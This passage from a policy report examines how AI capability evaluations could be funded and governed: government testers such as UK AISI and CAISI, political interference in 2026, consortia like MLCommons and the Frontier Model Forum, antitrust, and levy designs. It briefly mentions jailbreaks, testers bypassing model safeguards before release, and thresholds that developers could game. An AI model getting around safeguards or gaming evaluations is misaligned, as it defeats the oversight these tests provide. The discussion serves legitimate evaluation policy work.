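These are good returns, but NIST commissioned both studies, and it did not pick the programmes at random. Both also depend on people in the industry estimating what would have happened without NIST, which is hard to know. With results as far apart as 4.5 and 113, an average figure is a poor guide to a new field. The studies make it plausible that public measurement can pay for itself many times over, but they don't show that the next programme will.

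### What governments spend on testing AI

UK AISI is much larger than the other main state tester. It is part of DSIT, tests leading systems before their release, advises policymakers and gives research grants. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and now has over 100 technical staff. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26. It will be £60 million a year for the following four years, with no allowance for inflation, while the National Measurement System's budget rises from £130 million to £145 million.

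Its American counterpart, CAISI, is a small office within NIST. It manages voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, largely because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports independent evaluators.

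At the prices in the last section, $10 million would build only five $2 million tests, with nothing left to run them or pay the staff. Epoch AI's October grant from Coefficient Giving was more than twice as large, though it may have to last for several years.

Congress has begun to consider a larger sum. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Authorisation only sets a level that Congress may later fund, and the appropriations committees still decide each year what to spend. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the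 appropriations committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million.

The Senate's spending plans for 2027 are less specific. In its opening summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields that the bill supports at NIST and two other science agencies. The $20 million in the House proposal would be roughly one four-thousandth of the bill's total of about $81 billion, so affordability is not the obstacle. Obernolte gave a better reason to hesitate, which is that nobody yet knows how much money CAISI needs to do its job.

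### NIST's tests on undisclosed data

NIST started a second programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It is separate from CAISI and much closer to NIST's traditional work. The AITE road map describes a sealed environment for testing models on data that their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations supply the datasets and define a useful task for each one. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with the scores and their uncertainty.

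Under this division of labour, taxpayers fund the shared evaluation infrastructure, while data providers bear much of the cost of writing test items, which is among the hardest costs to reduce (see the last section). A laboratory with unusual data gets careful measurements of leading models on its own problem without running the evaluation itself. The developer learns how its model compares with others on the same terms. NIST promises in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* to protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material.

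AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST describes the tests as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It already works in genomics, hosting Genome in a Bottle, a consortium that produces reference genomes. NIST hopes to expand the programme through four phases to hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates and says progress will depend on capacity and how many outsiders take part. It also warns users not to expect similar results on other data.

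AITE therefore demonstrates the method well but does not yet meet the need for hard public evaluations. A buyer choosing between two general-purpose models would learn little from how one of them analyses images of quantum dots. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

A kilogram does not become heavier because people weigh it. AI models, by contrast, can outgrow a hard test within months.

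Reference materials and AI benchmarks also differ in how publishing the answers affects them. A laboratory can use a reference material because its certificate lists the correct values. A benchmark published with its answers soon measures what models have memorized. NIST's sealed environment is meant to prevent this, but outsiders have to trust NIST about what it contains.

Short lifetimes also weaken the economic case. Suppose a reference material costs $1 million to develop and brings $450,000 of benefits a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, its benefits are 4.5 times its cost, the same ratio as for the cholesterol standards. If it stopped being useful after eight months, its benefits would total only $300,000, less than a third of its cost. Hard AI tests may well be worth far more per month than cholesterol standards, because so much money, and possibly safety, depends on them. But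 supporters have to show that, and can't assume the same returns as older programmes.

The comparison with measurement institutes fits evaluation methods better than test items. Ways of estimating uncertainty, recording runs and deciding how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities remain useful after a particular set of questions no longer is. UK AISI's Inspect, for example, is open-source evaluation software that other organisations can use with their own tasks. Measurement institutes are also used to replacing reference materials. When customers use up a batch, the institute makes another and measures it with the same methods.

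CAISI has built something like a traceable scale. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines tasks from several benchmarks using a version of item response theory. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model would solve a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would have ten-to-one odds and solve it about 91% of the time.

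A scale of this kind could remain usable after its original tests are replaced, as long as evaluators run some models on both the old tasks and the new ones. But those links are much weaker than the chain of comparisons behind a kilogram. Kimi K3's place on the scale was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for the other models. The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model's skill across different kinds of cyberattack.

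### Whether public bodies can keep up

Government testers can run existing tests quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the two governments published their assessment a week later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, came out 22 days after the model's release.

More thorough tests take longer. UK AISI has described three tiers of testing, in which worrying results at one tier lead to more intensive work at the next. Light automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Standard tests with some expert attacks take another one to two weeks, and full expert testing, sometimes with trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks more. The current US framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. If the first two tiers took two weeks each, testers would have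 at most two days left for the third.

Building new tests is harder still. The Kimi K3 assessment relied on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. The full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading US models already complete 28.5 steps on average, and the two best finish the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Both governments will soon need harder tests to tell the strongest models apart.

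Public budgets are hard to use for AI evaluations because Congress normally decides on a year's spending before anyone knows which models will appear that year, and competitive bidding for contracts adds more delay. An agency that waited for the next annual budget to replace a test like ARC-AGI-3 could easily have been too late. The House bill would also cap how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, though Obernolte tried to remove the limit.

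A public body can fix these problems by keeping a reserve of unused items, signing standing contracts with teams of experts, or employing the test writers itself, much as UK AISI has done with its technical staff. It needs money that it can spend quickly on work that nobody could specify a year earlier. Legislators often dislike giving agencies that freedom, and the case for taxpayer funding depends on persuading them to do so.

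### Political control

A publicly funded body may also take orders from politicians. Events in the United States in 2026 give this objection a lot of support.

In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job as head of CAISI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had been unable to keep stable leadership and noted that the director of NIST was filling in. In May, the Commerce Department had also announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), but the page describing them soon disappeared from the department's website. Reuters could not get an explanation, though the link later led to CAISI's own site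 (ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing internally.

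Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also complained. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help the whole research community and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

The pause was not total, since the GLM-5.2 report and the Kimi K3 assessment both came out in July, after the reported instruction. But both concern Chinese models, and the summary of the Kimi K3 assessment gives the results of the strongest US models only as a group. Khanna's letter also says that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan had called for that work. AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong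 unless publication ended altogether after the summer.

The rules for testing are even less public than the results. The June order asked for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their models before release. In early August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was complete and that the White House would not say what was in it. The order had classified the benchmarking process and the threshold for deciding which models count, but not the framework itself. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

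According to details leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers only "state-of-the-art" models, a term it does not clearly define. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) noted that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access to models. A smaller developer could therefore be unable to tell whether the framework would cover its next model.

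Attempts to get the documents have mostly failed. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In December, VandeHei (2026) likened a separate NSA effort to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

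In AP's November report, two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. (By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Critics told AP that the centre might change or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

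This last report is the weakest evidence because it relies on two unnamed people who had already left government. The secrecy of the framework is the best established, since officials confirmed it themselves. Taxpayers funded the work but could not see most of it. Although none of these accounts describes anyone altering a test result, they show political control over who runs the tests, which rules apply and what the public may read, which is enough to defeat much of the purpose of a public evaluation.

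There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing cyber test items could help attackers and let developers train on them, and an exact threshold would be easy to game if it were public. But neither risk requires the government to hide the general procedure or the names of its partners.

The danger also seems to vary with the subject. CAISI's parent institute launched AITE, which has a public leaderboard, in the same summer that CAISI's reports were in doubt. Few politicians care how well a model reads images of quantum dots, but they care a great deal about whether a leading American product can break into computer networks. A public tester's independence is therefore least secure on the questions where people most need an answer.

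### How supporters reply

Many supporters want Congress to protect CAISI by law. Transformer argues that the House bill would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI and would help it attract staff. A firm legal basis would probably help CAISI survive, but it would not guarantee independence. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the classified tests, has its own statute, yet the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reports that the administration has cut a third of its staff and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. A law aimed at the problems of 2026 would have to do more than confirm that CAISI exists. It could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results by a deadline unless it explains in writing what it has withheld and why.

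Multi-year funding would make it harder to punish a tester for an unwelcome report. Britain's four-year plan for UK AISI provides some of this protection, although a future government could revise it. The American bill covers six years, but Congress would still vote on the money annually.

Another safeguard is for several countries to test the same models, so that if the US government suppressed a result, the British government might still publish one. Under an agreement from 1999, measurement institutes from many countries regularly measure the same objects and publish how far their answers differ, so an institute that drifted or gave in to pressure would stand out. AI testers have started to work together in a similar way, with the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and shared guidance from their international network, NAAIMES.

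That only works if the UK government has access to the model. Most of the leading developers are American, and they give UK AISI early access by agreement, not because British law requires it. In June the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market for a time. Such controls could also keep a model from foreign testers. Even with access, a tester without legal powers can only advise. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords complaining that UK AISI had found ways around the two models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both.

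Britain is nevertheless the best evidence that a government can pay for hard tests and publish the results. UK AISI published results on the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro in mid-2026, and planned to do the same for Kimi K3. Transformer found that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The lack of CAISI findings may partly reflect what it was free to disclose, but UK AISI's findings show that a well-funded state tester can find problems that developers then acknowledge in public.

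UK AISI is still part of a ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In September the chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a meeting request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. British ministers have let the institute publish, but we can't tell from its record what would happen if one of them wanted it to stop.

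## The case for shared consortia and standards bodies

AI developers compete for the same customers, but they all need buyers to believe their scores. None gains much from building a private copy of a test that its rivals are also building, so supporters of consortia argue that the firms should build it once, together, and split the cost. A government can help by funding the start of the work or providing a neutral host.

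The earlier example with invented numbers shows what cooperation could add. A test that cost I million dollars was worth 20√I million to society, but a producer who captured 20% of that value invested only $4 million. If four developers each capture 20% and invest together, they capture 80%, or 16√I million dollars, so they gain by investing until 8/√I = 1, at I = 64. The net gain to society rises from $36 million to $96 million, out of a possible $100 million.

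In this example, each member pays $16 million and gets $32 million of value. But if one firm left, the other three would still invest $36 million, and the firm that left would get $24 million of value for free, compared with a net $16 million if it had stayed. A voluntary consortium therefore needs a way to keep its members, such as reserving access for those who pay or using public money to reduce their dues.

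Danger tests are a harder case because a warning about biological weapons would mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers. If each of the four firms captured only 2% of the value, together they would invest $640,000.

### The human reference genome

Geneticists have shared a human reference genome, a sequence of about three billion DNA letters with numbered positions, for more than twenty years. A machine that reads a patient's DNA usually produces millions of fragments, and software places each one where it best matches the reference. Differences between the patient's DNA and the reference are called variants. Doctors in different countries can discuss the same variant because they use the same numbering.

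Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for the Human Genome Project. The US share cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and Wellcome funded much of the British work. The laboratories agreed in 1996 to publish new sequence within about a day. Celera, a private competitor, sold access to its own version. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had always been public. Later research and product development were 20 to 30% lower for the Celera genes, even though the public project re-sequenced them within about two years.

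The Genome Reference Consortium now maintains the reference. Its core members are the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, the European Bioinformatics Institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute and Washington University in St. Louis. They investigate errors that users report and issue most corrections as patches, which don't change the numbering. A major new version does change it, so laboratories have to convert their records. The last major version, GRCh38, came out in 2013, and the consortium later postponed its successor indefinitely. The cost of this upkeep is spread over several institutes' budgets, so the total is not obvious.

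About 70% of the human reference genome comes from one man, who answered a newspaper advertisement in Buffalo, New York. If a patient has a stretch of DNA that the reference lacks, software that compares the two may misplace or discard its fragments. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium set out to fix this by sequencing many more people. Its reference is a graph in which DNA that everyone shares appears once, with branches where people differ.

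The US National Human Genome Research Institute started the programme in 2019 with about $29.5 million over five years. *A Draft Human Pangenome Reference* (Liao, Asri and colleagues, 2023) combined the genomes of 47 people and added 119 million DNA letters that GRCh38 lacked. Using it reduced errors in finding small variants by 34%. A second release in 2025 covered more than 200 people.

That initial funding comes to about $5.9 million a year, roughly enough to keep replacing two AI tests that each cost $2 million and last eight months. But the reference genome shows only that separate institutions can maintain a common reference with public and charitable money. Rival companies did not pay for it, so it is little evidence of whether competitors would fund one themselves.

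### Genome in a Bottle

Companies play a larger part in Genome in a Bottle (GIAB), the consortium that NIST hosts. To measure how often its machines and software make mistakes, a laboratory that sequences patients' genomes needs a genome whose variants are already known. GIAB supplies seven. One comes from a woman in Utah, and the other six come from two families of three, one of Ashkenazi Jewish and one of Han Chinese ancestry.

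GIAB grows a large batch of cells from each donor, extracts the DNA and has it sequenced with several technologies. *Extensive Sequencing of Seven Human Genomes* (Zook, Catoe and colleagues, 2016) describes data from 12 technologies, including some from competing companies. Each technology has its own typical errors. Short fragments, for example, are hard to place in regions that occur several times in the genome, while some long-read machines used to miscount runs of the same letter.

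The consortium then combines the results into one answer set. Where the methods agree and show no sign of a shared error, it accepts the answer. Where they disagree, it discounts any method that shows signs of a known type of error. If the disagreement remains, GIAB leaves the position out. The families provide another check. A child inherits almost every variant from a parent, so a variant that neither parent has is suspicious.

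GIAB publishes the resulting list of variants along with a map of the regions where it trusts the list. A laboratory sequences the same DNA and compares its own list with GIAB's inside those regions. Two numbers summarise the result:

recall = true variants found / all true variants

precision = true variants found / all variants reported

A laboratory with 99.9% recall would still miss about 4,000 of 4 million variants, and a few of those could matter to a patient.

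Leaving out disputed positions made the early answer sets reliable but also too easy, because the disputed positions tend to be the difficult ones. Later versions used newer technologies that read longer stretches of DNA. *Benchmarking Challenging Small Variants with Linked and Long Reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trusted regions for one genome, HG002, grew from 85% to 92% of the main chromosomes. The new version revealed eight times as many missed variants as the old one in the same short-read results, because the old version had skipped many of the places where the laboratory method failed.

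Anyone can download the sequencing data, answer sets and region maps. NIST sells tubes of the DNA, and the Coriell Institute, a non-profit cell bank, sells both the cells and the DNA. The two families also agreed to commercial use, so companies can sell their own test materials made from the same cells. NIST pays its own staff, but companies have contributed sequencing data, so NIST's spending alone would understate the total cost.

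The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used GIAB samples in public competitions. In the 2016 Truth Challenge, entrants analysed one genome with published answers and another, HG002, whose answers GIAB withheld until entries closed. A repeat in 2020 drew 64 entries from 20 teams. The teams could practise on HG002, but GIAB held back its new, harder answers for that donor's parents. After GIAB released those answers, teams could practise on the parents' genomes too.

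Regulators also use this kind of reference to assess products. When the FDA authorised Illumina's MiSeqDx sequencer for clinical use in 2013, it compared the machine's results with a reference it had developed with NIST. In its 2018 guidance on tests for inherited disease, the FDA pointed developers towards well-characterised samples for measuring accuracy. The regulator can therefore use a common test instead of building a new one for every applicant.

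### How standards bodies pay their way

Many standards bodies fund themselves through membership dues, document sales and certification, in which a company pays to have someone check that it meets a standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) relies on membership dues and sales of its standards. Its members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain, and their dues depend largely on the size of their countries' economies. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI, costs roughly 200 Swiss francs for about 50 pages. ISO leaves certification to others, including BSI, which runs a large certification business.

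Dues and sales pay for only part of the work. ISO has estimated that its central office accounts for about a fifth of the system's cost. The rest falls on national bodies and employers, who give their experts time off and pay for their travel. A large technology company can send people to every meeting for years, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to a single meeting.

Attendance can decide a vote on standards. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes widely used safety codes, was once about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and paid their expenses. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, could be liable under antitrust law.

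Selling standards puts them behind paywalls, even when a law relies on them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to four toy-safety standards that the European Commission had refused to release. Consensus is also slow. According to ISO, a standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, and a draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. If tests each lasted eight months, as ARC-AGI-3 did, four could wear out in succession during those three years.

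ISO's model is therefore better suited to methods, such as how to report uncertainty, than to hard test questions. A test publisher could not fund itself by selling documents, because selling the questions would expose them. It would have to rely on membership dues or testing fees.

### MLCommons

MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a benchmark for AI hardware, is the AI consortium most like a traditional standards body. It draws on membership fees, and by 2025 it had more than 125 members and affiliates, including Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD.

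MLCommons's best-known product, MLPerf, measures how quickly computers train and run AI models. In the training test, a company's score is the time its system takes to train a model to a set quality. Companies run the test themselves, and competitors, who have a reason to look for faults, inspect one another's submissions before MLCommons publishes the results. MLCommons also replaces old tasks, and in 2025 it swapped a GPT-3 training task for one based on the newer Llama 3.1. Competitors can evidently maintain a demanding benchmark for years, at least when it measures speed.

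MLCommons has also built a safety test, AILuminate. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), the first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Half are a practice set, and the rest are hidden for official testing. Software judges whether each response breaks the rules, and the model receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

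AILuminate has a held-out set and a common scale, which many AI tests lack. But it only measures whether a model gives unacceptable answers. A model that knew how to make a biological weapon and always refused to explain could score as well as one that knew nothing about biology. A regulator has to be able to distinguish these two models to decide how much protection each needs.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

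The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit concerned mainly with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Members have to show that they can build or deploy leading models. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and their representatives oversee it.

The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. Those totals are consistent with four members paying $500,000 each in the first year and six in the second, though the report does not state the fee. The Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, as republished by Siviq, records spending of about $1.03 million, about a fifth of it on legal services. Each voting member may appoint one director, according to the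 filing.

Larger sums have gone through the AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million, less than a quarter of the cost of training one leading model. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

Some of that money did produce hard tests. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, many with original photographs. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, *Virology Capabilities Test*, 2025). Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, the prompts were still awaiting a review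 of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

The second round continued this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a SecureBio project to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, cybersecurity evaluations at the University of Illinois, and an industrial-control benchmark from Nemesys. The fund chose the 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, which hints at unmet demand, though some of the rejected proposals may have been weak or unrelated to testing.

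Grants of this kind can pay for writing a test, but they do not cover its upkeep. The fund requested second-round proposals in late 2024 and awarded the money in November 2025, a longer gap than ARC-AGI-3 lasted under OpenAI's own setup. After the two rounds, less than $3 million of the $12 million can be left, even before administrative costs. The Forum says it will spend the remainder on narrow research projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

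The fund has also lost some of its distance from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum now manages grants to outside evaluators, including SecureBio and Apollo Research, and its board is made up of representatives of the companies they evaluate. No single company controls the fund, and this doesn't show that the Forum has favoured lenient tests. But a future applicant might reasonably wonder whether an embarrassing result would affect its chances of getting a grant.

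Much of the Frontier Model Forum's other work concerns methods. Its report on third-party assessments says that the lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare. The report describes members' practices but does not set a standard. The Forum has come closer to setting one in cybersecurity. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offers a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, by what they make possible, how broadly they work, and how easy they are to find and use. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

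Members also exchange information privately under a March 2025 agreement that lets them tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This information is a club good, useful to six companies but of little direct help to a buyer or hospital that cannot see it.

Neither consortium offers an equivalent of GIAB for dangerous capabilities. MLCommons maintains tests and keeps some prompts hidden, but its AILuminate benchmark measures behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities. The Forum focuses on dangerous capabilities, but it pays other organisations to write tests and has announced no permanent programme to renew them.

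### How far the genome precedent fits

Programmers can tune genome software to its benchmark too. Google's DeepVariant, which uses a neural network to find variants, was trained on GIAB genomes, so its developers kept one chromosome out of the training data to check the result. If they had tuned the program too closely to the known answers, it should do worse on a genome outside the training data.

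GIAB, however, can detect tuning with a fresh test of about the same difficulty, which it can get by recruiting a new volunteer. An AI consortium needs questions that are harder as well as new, because models improve. It therefore has to keep paying for new work, whereas a genome consortium can come close to finishing its work on a given person's DNA.

Outsiders can also check GIAB's answers, which they can't do for an AI test with hidden items. Anyone who doubts a GIAB answer can buy the same DNA and sequence it.

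The companies that contribute data to GIAB are also judged by it, so their conflict of interest resembles that of AI companies that fund evaluations of their own models. A sequencing company would prefer an answer set that leaves out the regions where its machines do badly. Industry involvement is less worrying when a neutral host chooses the questions. NIST limits the companies' influence by combining data from competing technologies, publishing it and making the final decisions itself.

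The newest plan for an AI standards body has no such host. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US brokers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wanted "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, for large-scale testing before models are released. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

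FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator. The companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Steele (2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

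The working group was still debating whether the new body would test anything, according to Li Jia of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, who also relies on The Information's reporting. This was partly because some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests. The body would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first group, although they could be covered later. Three companies would thus have a large say in who counts as a frontier developer and which tests their rivals' models must pass. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

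### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Under a 2004 law, courts apply that rule to the work of standards bodies, and a body that notifies the government in advance faces ordinary rather than triple damages. That protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

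An agreement to fund a test and publish everyone's scores should be fairly easy to defend, since it gives buyers better information. A promise by all members to hold back any model that scores above some level is much riskier, because the firms would be agreeing to restrict what they sell. Rivals could also object if the consortium refused to test their models or charged a fee that only its largest members could afford.

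The disputes of 2026 were mostly about slowing AI development. Companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A private lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already illegally agreed to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). These disputes give company lawyers reason to be nervous about any joint project, though they don't make a shared test unlawful.

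Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not say who made which comment, so its summary is a rough guide to expert opinion.

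The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A consortium can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies to such requests, and a consortium planning a short-lived test would need them.

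## The case for a levy on AI developers

In a voluntary consortium, each member has a reason to leave and let the others pay. A levy removes that option because the law requires every developer to pay it. A legislature could also base the levy on a test's value to everyone, rather than its value to each firm, even for a danger test that mostly protects people who aren't the developers' customers.

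Supporters also argue that it is fair for developers to pay to find out how large the risks of their models are, because they create those risks and profit from selling the models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add an argument from the economist Steven Shavell. A firm doing something risky usually knows more about the danger than outsiders do, but it may spend too little on studying or reducing it. Hospitals and businesses also benefit from good evaluations, so one could argue that they should pay a share. Under a levy they probably would, because developers would pass some of the cost on in their prices.

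Under most versions of the levy, developers pay but don't choose the evaluator or direct its work. An evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had with the banks that paid them before the 2008 crisis.

### Three designs for a fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI companies set up a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Their inspiration was German boiler inspectors. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜVs, inspection bodies that now also certify vehicles and medical devices.

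In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy non-profit, proposed a federal clearinghouse instead. Its paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence. Private auditors would therefore do the testing, and the clearinghouse would accredit them and oversee their work. Kalkar and colleagues' plan, published in November, relies on a new law that would force companies to pay.

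The plans differ mainly in whether companies must pay. The Federation's clearinghouse would collect fees from companies that opt in, and Koivula and Tlaie's fund also relies on voluntary contributions. Neither is strictly a levy, and both have the same free-rider problem as the consortium. Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will eventually charge independently tested companies lower premiums, but they accept that this would require stronger liability laws.

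Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts, shows the strengths and limits of a voluntary arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into a trust to run the board for six years. Meta cannot take the money back, and the trust holds the members' contracts. But the board cannot continue indefinitely unless Meta keeps adding to the trust.

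The plans also calculate contributions differently. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. They compare this with what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would instead base the fee on the work a company's models are likely to require, including how often the models change and how complicated they are to assess, with a sliding scale for company size.

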